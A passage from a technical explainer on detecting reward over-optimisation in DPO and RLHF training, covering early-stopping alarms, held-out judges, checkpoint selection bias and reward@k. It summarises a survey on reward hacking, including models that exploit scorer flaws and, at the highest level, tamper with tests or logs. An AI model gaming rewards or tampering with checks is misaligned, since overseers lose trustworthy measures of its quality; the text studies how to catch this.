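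Real runs may also produce more false alarms because many level off, whereas the simulated healthy runs kept improving. If scores differ only by independent noise, any three in a row have a one-in-six chance of showing two declines. The chance of at least one such sequence is 52% over six evaluations and 77% over ten. Stopping a run that has levelled off does little harm if the best checkpoint is kept, but the alarm does not prove over-optimisation.

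The alarm also comes late. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, two declines take up nearly a third of the run, and EvalStop saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time. The saving rose to 24.1% with evaluations after every 5% of training and fell to 0.7% with evaluations after every 30%. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is a replay of the detector on real training records.

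### A second reward model or judge

EvalStop does not specify where the evaluation scores come from. For open-ended writing, the usual source is a second reward model or a language model judge that is not used in training. The engineer chooses a fixed set of prompts, samples responses from the policy at regular intervals during training, and scores them with both the training reward model and the second scorer. If the training reward model's score rises while the other falls, the policy may be exploiting errors in the training reward model.

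Miao and colleagues tracked GPT-4 win rates against the supervised model in this way. With a standard reward model, the win rate dropped markedly late in training. With InfoRM, their improved reward model, it held up on helpfulness prompts but still declined somewhat on harmlessness prompts. The GPT-4 comparisons thus detected a problem that InfoRM had not fully solved.

The method works only to the extent that the two scorers make different mistakes. Suppose the policy's true quality falls by 1 point, but the training reward model wrongly adds 3 points because the answers have become longer, so its score rises by 2. The score from a judge without this bias would fall by 1. With a quarter of the bias, the judge's score would fall by only 0.25, which sampling noise could easily hide. With half the bias, it would rise by 0.5, and the method would miss the decline. In this example, the judge's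 score falls only if the judge has less than a third of the reward model's bias.

Two reward models are likely to share errors if they start from the same supervised model and are trained on the same preference pairs, and combining them doesn't necessarily remove those errors. Miao and colleagues found that training against an ensemble of reward models led to fewer over-optimised responses, but that the policies remained vulnerable. A scorer with a different base model and different training data is a better choice, although it can still share common biases, such as a bias towards long answers.

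The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains these shared errors more broadly. It defines reward hacking as any case in which a model gets a high reward without meeting the real objective. Its central idea, the proxy compression hypothesis, is that a reward compresses many qualities into a simple score, so very different responses can receive the same one. For example, a flawed scorer may rate a valid proof and an invented argument equally, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. A second scorer that loses the same information can't tell them apart either.

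In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four levels. A second judge should help most when a policy exploits a weakness peculiar to one evaluator. It is less reliable against surface features such as length or flattery, which appeal to many judges, and against false reasoning that leads to a correct final answer, unless the judge checks the steps. At the fourth level, a model tampers with the tests or logs, which would also mislead a second judge that relies on them. Wang and colleagues also warn that updating the evaluator along with the policy can leave both with the same blind spots.

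A held-out scorer is therefore more useful alongside a different kind of evidence, such as exact-answer tests or a count of refusals. It also has to stay out of the reward, because the policy can learn to exploit it once training optimises its score.

### Which detectors can work for DPO

DPO has no separate reward score, and its implicit reward on fresh samples tracks KL divergence rather than quality. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires an outside score or signals such as the entropy of the most likely tokens.

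A held-out judge needs only sampled responses, so it works for DPO as it does for RLHF. The decline to look for appears in Rafailov and colleagues' win-rate curves, which rose and then fell within single DPO runs. EvalStop's rule could also monitor the judge's win rates, but its published results don't show how well that would work, because none of its simulated DPO jobs became over-optimised. Their scores rose and then levelled off.

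One could in principle apply the latent-space detectors to responses from a DPO policy, but this would require training an InfoRM, which can use the same preference pairs, and sampling from both the supervised model and the policy. These steps give up part of DPO's main advantage, which is that it needs little compute. The main experiments with the Cluster Separation Index and the MOP used PPO, and R2M used RLOO and GRPO, so their results don't establish error rates for DPO.

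Some DPO failures may be hard to catch with an outlier test, even with a suitable encoder. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, Llama 3 8B already complied with about a quarter of unsafe requests before DPO, and DPO made it refuse far fewer. A compliant answer would therefore not necessarily be an outlier among the starting model's responses.

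## Maximum score, final score and the choice of checkpoint

A training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different steps, and someone has to choose which one to use. Many papers report only the best score. Unlike a final score, which involves no selection, a "best" score can refer to any of three different selections.

| Score | Candidates | What it helps to decide |
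|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | Saved copies from one run | When to stop and which copy to keep |
| Best run | Runs with different settings or random seeds | Which settings to use |
| Best of k samples | k responses from one model to the same prompt | How good the output could be if someone picked the best response |
| Final score | Only the model at the last planned step | How well the recipe works if nobody intervenes |

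Here, the maximum score is the best evaluation result among a run's checkpoints, and the final score is the result at the run's last step. A published score can result from several selections, such as choosing the best checkpoint of the best run in a search.

### Which scores can select a checkpoint

Under over-optimisation, the proxy reward can't identify the best checkpoint. In the earlier worked example of a gold-reward curve, a proxy reward that kept rising up to a KL of 403 would be highest at the last checkpoint, where the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value. Scoring more responses with the same reward model doesn't help, because the error comes from the reward model, not sampling.

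A trusted evaluation on held-out prompts is also noisy, but the noise isn't systematically biased towards late checkpoints, and it mainly causes wrong choices between checkpoints of similar quality. With 500 comparisons per checkpoint, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 49% will score higher than one with 51% about a quarter of the time, and choosing it gives up 2 points of win rate. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 50% will score higher than one with 60% less than one time in a thousand.

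Proxy rewards are also a poor basis for comparing the final models of two methods. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, the proposed method and PPO ended with similar reward scores, but the proposed method had the higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o mini, at every KL coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, giving a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the consistent advantage across coefficients is better evidence than any single win rate.

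The same problem arises outside preference training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour in models fine-tuned on them. One of their methods uses reinforcement learning to train a data generator to optimise a surrogate, the log-probability of prewritten answers that show the behaviour minus that of neutral answers. Like the DPO margin, this surrogate is a difference between log-probabilities of existing text.

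The team fine-tuned a model on each candidate dataset and sampled its responses. A stronger judge model, which the search had never used, then rated how clearly the responses showed the behaviour. The team chose the final datasets using these ratings as well as the search's own scores, because a search can exploit the scores it optimises.

### Why the best score looks too good

Even a trusted evaluation gives too high a score, on average, if someone uses it both to select a checkpoint and to report that checkpoint's result. Suppose a run has ten equally good checkpoints, each with a true win rate of 50%, and an engineer scores each on 500 independent win-or-lose comparisons. The standard error of each score is

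$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best checkpoint will therefore score about 53.4% on average, 3.4 points too high, although it is no better than the others.

The same calculation gives the average bias, in percentage points, for other numbers of checkpoints and comparisons:

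| Equally good checkpoints | 100 comparisons each | 500 comparisons each | 2,000 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, and quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. It is smaller when the checkpoints differ in quality. If one checkpoint is 10 points better than the rest, it will nearly always score highest, so picking the maximum adds almost no bias.

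Checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, which also reduces the bias. An unusually hard set of prompts lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't favour any one checkpoint. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the bias in the example is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - 0.5}$, which reduces it from 3.4 to 2.4 points.

An engineer can remove the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and then scoring only that checkpoint on a fresh set. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure. It compares the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development items, chooses the checkpoint from step 100, and only then runs the final evaluation on 945 other items.

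Searches over settings have the same problem, often with more candidates. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* compares 16 DPO configurations on a full benchmark. If 16 configurations were equally good, and each score had an independent standard error of 0.01, the highest score would overstate the true score by 0.018 on average.

A fresh test set can't remove luck in training. One random seed may produce a better model than another with the same settings. Anyone who uses that model's weights benefits, but someone who repeats the training with a new seed shouldn't expect the same advantage. To recommend one group of settings over another, a team needs several runs of each with different seeds.

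### What a gap between maximum and final score indicates

Even when a run has levelled off, noise will usually make its maximum score higher than its final score. With ten checkpoints and 500 independent comparisons for each, this gap averages 3.4 points. A much larger gap is a sign of over-optimisation or instability. A steady decline over several evaluations while the proxy reward rises suggests over-optimisation, whereas sudden drops and recoveries suggest instability.

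*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, reports gaps of both kinds. It scores about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 attempts each. Averaged over nine tasks, the best checkpoint beat the mean of the last five by 5.5 points for the method with the smallest gap and 13.6 for the method with the largest. With so few attempts, noise could account for all of the smaller gap. Noise can't explain the result for the method with the larger gap on closing a dishwasher, where average success peaked at 97.0% and ended at 27.2%.

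The reported score is the mean of the last five checkpoints because that rule could be fixed in advance. The mean also pools 500 attempts per run, so it is less noisy than the score of the last checkpoint alone. But it is a poor estimate of what the dishwasher runs could have achieved with early stopping, so the maximum is worth reporting too.

A final score depends on the planned length of the run. If win rate peaks at step 500, a run of 600 steps will have a better final score than a run of 2,000 steps, even if both follow the same curve up to step 600. Comparing methods by final score is fair only if the developers chose both run lengths with similar care.

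### Monitoring win rate during training

Validation loss is the most convenient signal for early stopping in a DPO run, but stopping at the lowest loss can select a worse model. Barla and colleagues, who proposed PEPO as a remedy for over-optimisation, plotted validation loss and win rate for ordinary DPO. The lowest loss and the highest win rate occurred at different checkpoints, and win rates tended to be better where the loss was higher. They trained with a single random seed, so the exact checkpoints are uncertain, but the mismatch is consistent with the weak link between loss and quality in larger studies.

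In an earlier example, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) trained a model with DPO for up to three epochs and evaluated it every half epoch. The loss was lowest and the accuracy highest after one epoch, but the reward of the model's responses was slightly higher after half an epoch. The paper still kept the one-epoch checkpoint. It suggests that the two measures may have disagreed because DPO is exactly equivalent to reward modelling only if the optimiser finds the true minimum.

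Win rate, unlike the loss, isn't a by-product of the training computation, but a team can measure it at each checkpoint. Barla and colleagues argue that early stopping isn't an option because monitoring win rate during training is impossible, yet in their own experiments they evaluated it every epoch, on 805 prompts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. For an 8-billion-parameter model, each evaluation took about 30 minutes on one processor, while an epoch of training on the full dataset took 3.61 hours.

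Lanchantin and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints, selecting them by held-out reward. Mahadik and colleagues ran all eleven of their benchmarks every 200 steps. Evaluation, which involved two judge models, took 29% of their study's total computing time. For the Qwen3 runs on the main dataset, the share fell from 64% at 0.6 billion parameters to 18% at 14 billion. A team that needs only one win rate would need far less computing time for evaluation.

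Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used a PPO trainer that normalised the advantages in each batch, which kept the gradient at about the same size throughout training. Once the reward score stopped rising, the gradient no longer had a useful direction but remained just as large, so the model gradually deteriorated. They therefore ran tests such as GSM8K and MMLU during training and used a decline in any of them as a stopping criterion.

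This rule is sensitive, but it can raise many false alarms. If a model has levelled off and five benchmarks vary independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will fall between two evaluations. Requiring a minimum decline or repeating the evaluation would make the rule more reliable.

Evaluating once per epoch, as Barla and colleagues did, would have missed the peaks that Rafailov and colleagues found within the first epoch.

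PEPO's main comparison with two other methods uses the maximum score of each. The win rates at the best epoch were:

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Choosing checkpoints on the same 805 prompts probably inflates all the scores by a point or two, which is too little to explain the gaps. However, PEPO's main advantage over DPO is that its win rate levels off where DPO's falls. These maxima don't reflect that, so final scores are a better test of it.

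### Choosing among runs before they finish

Comparing settings is more expensive than comparing checkpoints, because every configuration needs its own training run. Mahadik and colleagues tested whether scores from partly trained models could reduce this cost. They ranked the configurations at each model size about 30% of the way through training and compared the result with the final ranking. On their main dataset they used the average over all eleven benchmarks, and on UltraFeedback the average over the chat benchmarks:

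| Model size | Rank correlation, main dataset | Rank correlation, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

These correlations are much higher than those between validation loss and final quality. At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration at this stage was also the best at the end. But the best configuration for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was about the worst of the nine shared configurations at 4 billion. A short run of the target model was therefore a far better guide than a finished run of a smaller one.

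Choosing a configuration from early scores didn't always work. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was only 0.08 at step 96, about a fifth of the way through training, but rose to 0.72 by step 144. On the main dataset, the chat rankings for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were still poor at step 200. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing by score didn't identify the best configuration until step 1,400 of about 2,031, and the choice changed again at the last checkpoint before the end. Choosing at step 400 would still have given a normalised regret of only 0.145, where 0 is the best configuration and 1 the worst.

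Early scores are therefore more useful for eliminating weak configurations than for choosing the best one. Training 18 configurations for 30% of a run and finishing only the best four takes about as much compute as 8.2 full runs instead of 18, not counting evaluation. The early checkpoints in this study came from full-length runs, in which the learning rate was still nearly 80% of its peak at step 600. The ranking may be different in separate short runs where the learning rate falls to zero by step 600.

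The team also simulated automated searches by interpolating between the logged runs. Two methods, ASHA and BOHB, stopped weak candidates based on early scores, while another, CQR, trained every candidate to the end. With a time budget of eight full runs, only CQR clearly beat random search under all four ways of interpolating. ASHA and BOHB did better than CQR at 14 billion parameters under one of these interpolations, so the value of early stopping depended on the setting.

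Reward accuracy from the training log is easier to obtain than benchmark scores, but it tracked the final score less consistently. When Mahadik and colleagues ranked learning rates within each $\beta$, the correlation between reward accuracy and the final score was 0.95 and 1.00 for the two smallest models, and −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 for the larger ones. Each ranking contained only a few learning rates.

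Even with finished runs, the winner depends on the choice of benchmarks. The team repeatedly drew eleven benchmarks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and checked which of the nine shared configurations came first. The original winner came first in 48% to 71% of the draws, depending on model size. Chance would give 11%, so the ranking isn't arbitrary, but a configuration that wins by a small margin may lose on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

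### The best of k samples

A run's maximum and final scores usually measure the average quality of single responses. That average can rise while the model loses the ability to produce its best responses. This loss matters if developers plan to continue with reinforcement learning, which can reinforce a good response only if the model sometimes generates it.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on a language model from Thomson Reuters, check for this with a measure called reward@k. It is the expected reward of the best of $k$ responses to the same prompt. To estimate it, the evaluator samples $n \ge k$ responses, sorts their rewards from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, and averages the maximum over all possible groups of $k$:

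$$\text{reward@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} w_i\, r_{(i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of groups in which $r_{(i)}$ is the highest reward. The evaluator then averages the results over all prompts. If four responses earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, they form six pairs. The best reward is 0.4 in one pair, 0.6 in two and 1.0 in three, so reward@2 is 0.77. Reward@1 is the mean, 0.55, and reward@4 is 1.0.

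A model with a higher mean reward can still be narrower. For example, if one policy earns 0.6 with every response and another earns 0.9 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, the first has the higher mean (0.60 against 0.55) but the lower reward@4 (0.60 against 0.86). The first is the better choice for answering each prompt once, but a poor starting point for methods such as GRPO, which learn from differences between responses to the same prompt.

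The Thomson model went through two stages of DPO before reinforcement learning. The team compared it before and after DPO on prompts from the later reinforcement learning tasks, none of which they had used for DPO. The prompts covered summaries, varied user queries, citation quality in research reports, and questions about the model's identity. After DPO, reward@k was higher in all four groups at every $k$ tested, and it still rose with $k$. DPO had improved single responses without reducing the model to a narrow set of answers. The margin and accuracy also rose in both stages, but neither measure can rule out such narrowing.

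Reinforcement learning with GRPO had a different effect in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025). Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs raised the share of problems it solved in a single attempt but slightly lowered the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts, a loss that single-attempt scores would not show. The model also became more confident, and its samples became less varied.

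Reward@k can rise without any gain in variety, because it also rises at every $k$ when all of a policy's responses improve by the same amount. If reward@k barely increases with $k$, the samples earn similar rewards. At large $k$, as in best-of-n sampling, the highest-scoring response may be the one that the reward model overrates most. With a learned reward, a trusted judge should therefore check some of the top-scoring responses.

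### What to report

A report of a DPO or RLHF run should state the selection rule, the maximum score, the final score and the spread over random seeds. The rule should specify which measure selected the checkpoint, how many candidates there were, and whether the reported score comes from the same prompts. For a run with invented results, the report might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
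| Selection rule | Highest win rate among ten checkpoints per seed, on 500 development prompts |
| Maximum score on the development prompts | 63% |
| Selected checkpoints on 1,000 fresh prompts | 60% |
| Final checkpoints on the same fresh prompts | 52% |
| Standard deviation over three seeds | 2 points for the selected checkpoints, 6 for the final ones |

The 3-point drop on fresh prompts is about what selection bias would produce. The remaining 8-point gap suggests a real decline late in training, and the larger spread of the final scores means that the decline varied in size between seeds. When repeating this recipe, it is therefore better to evaluate checkpoints during the run than to rely on the last one.
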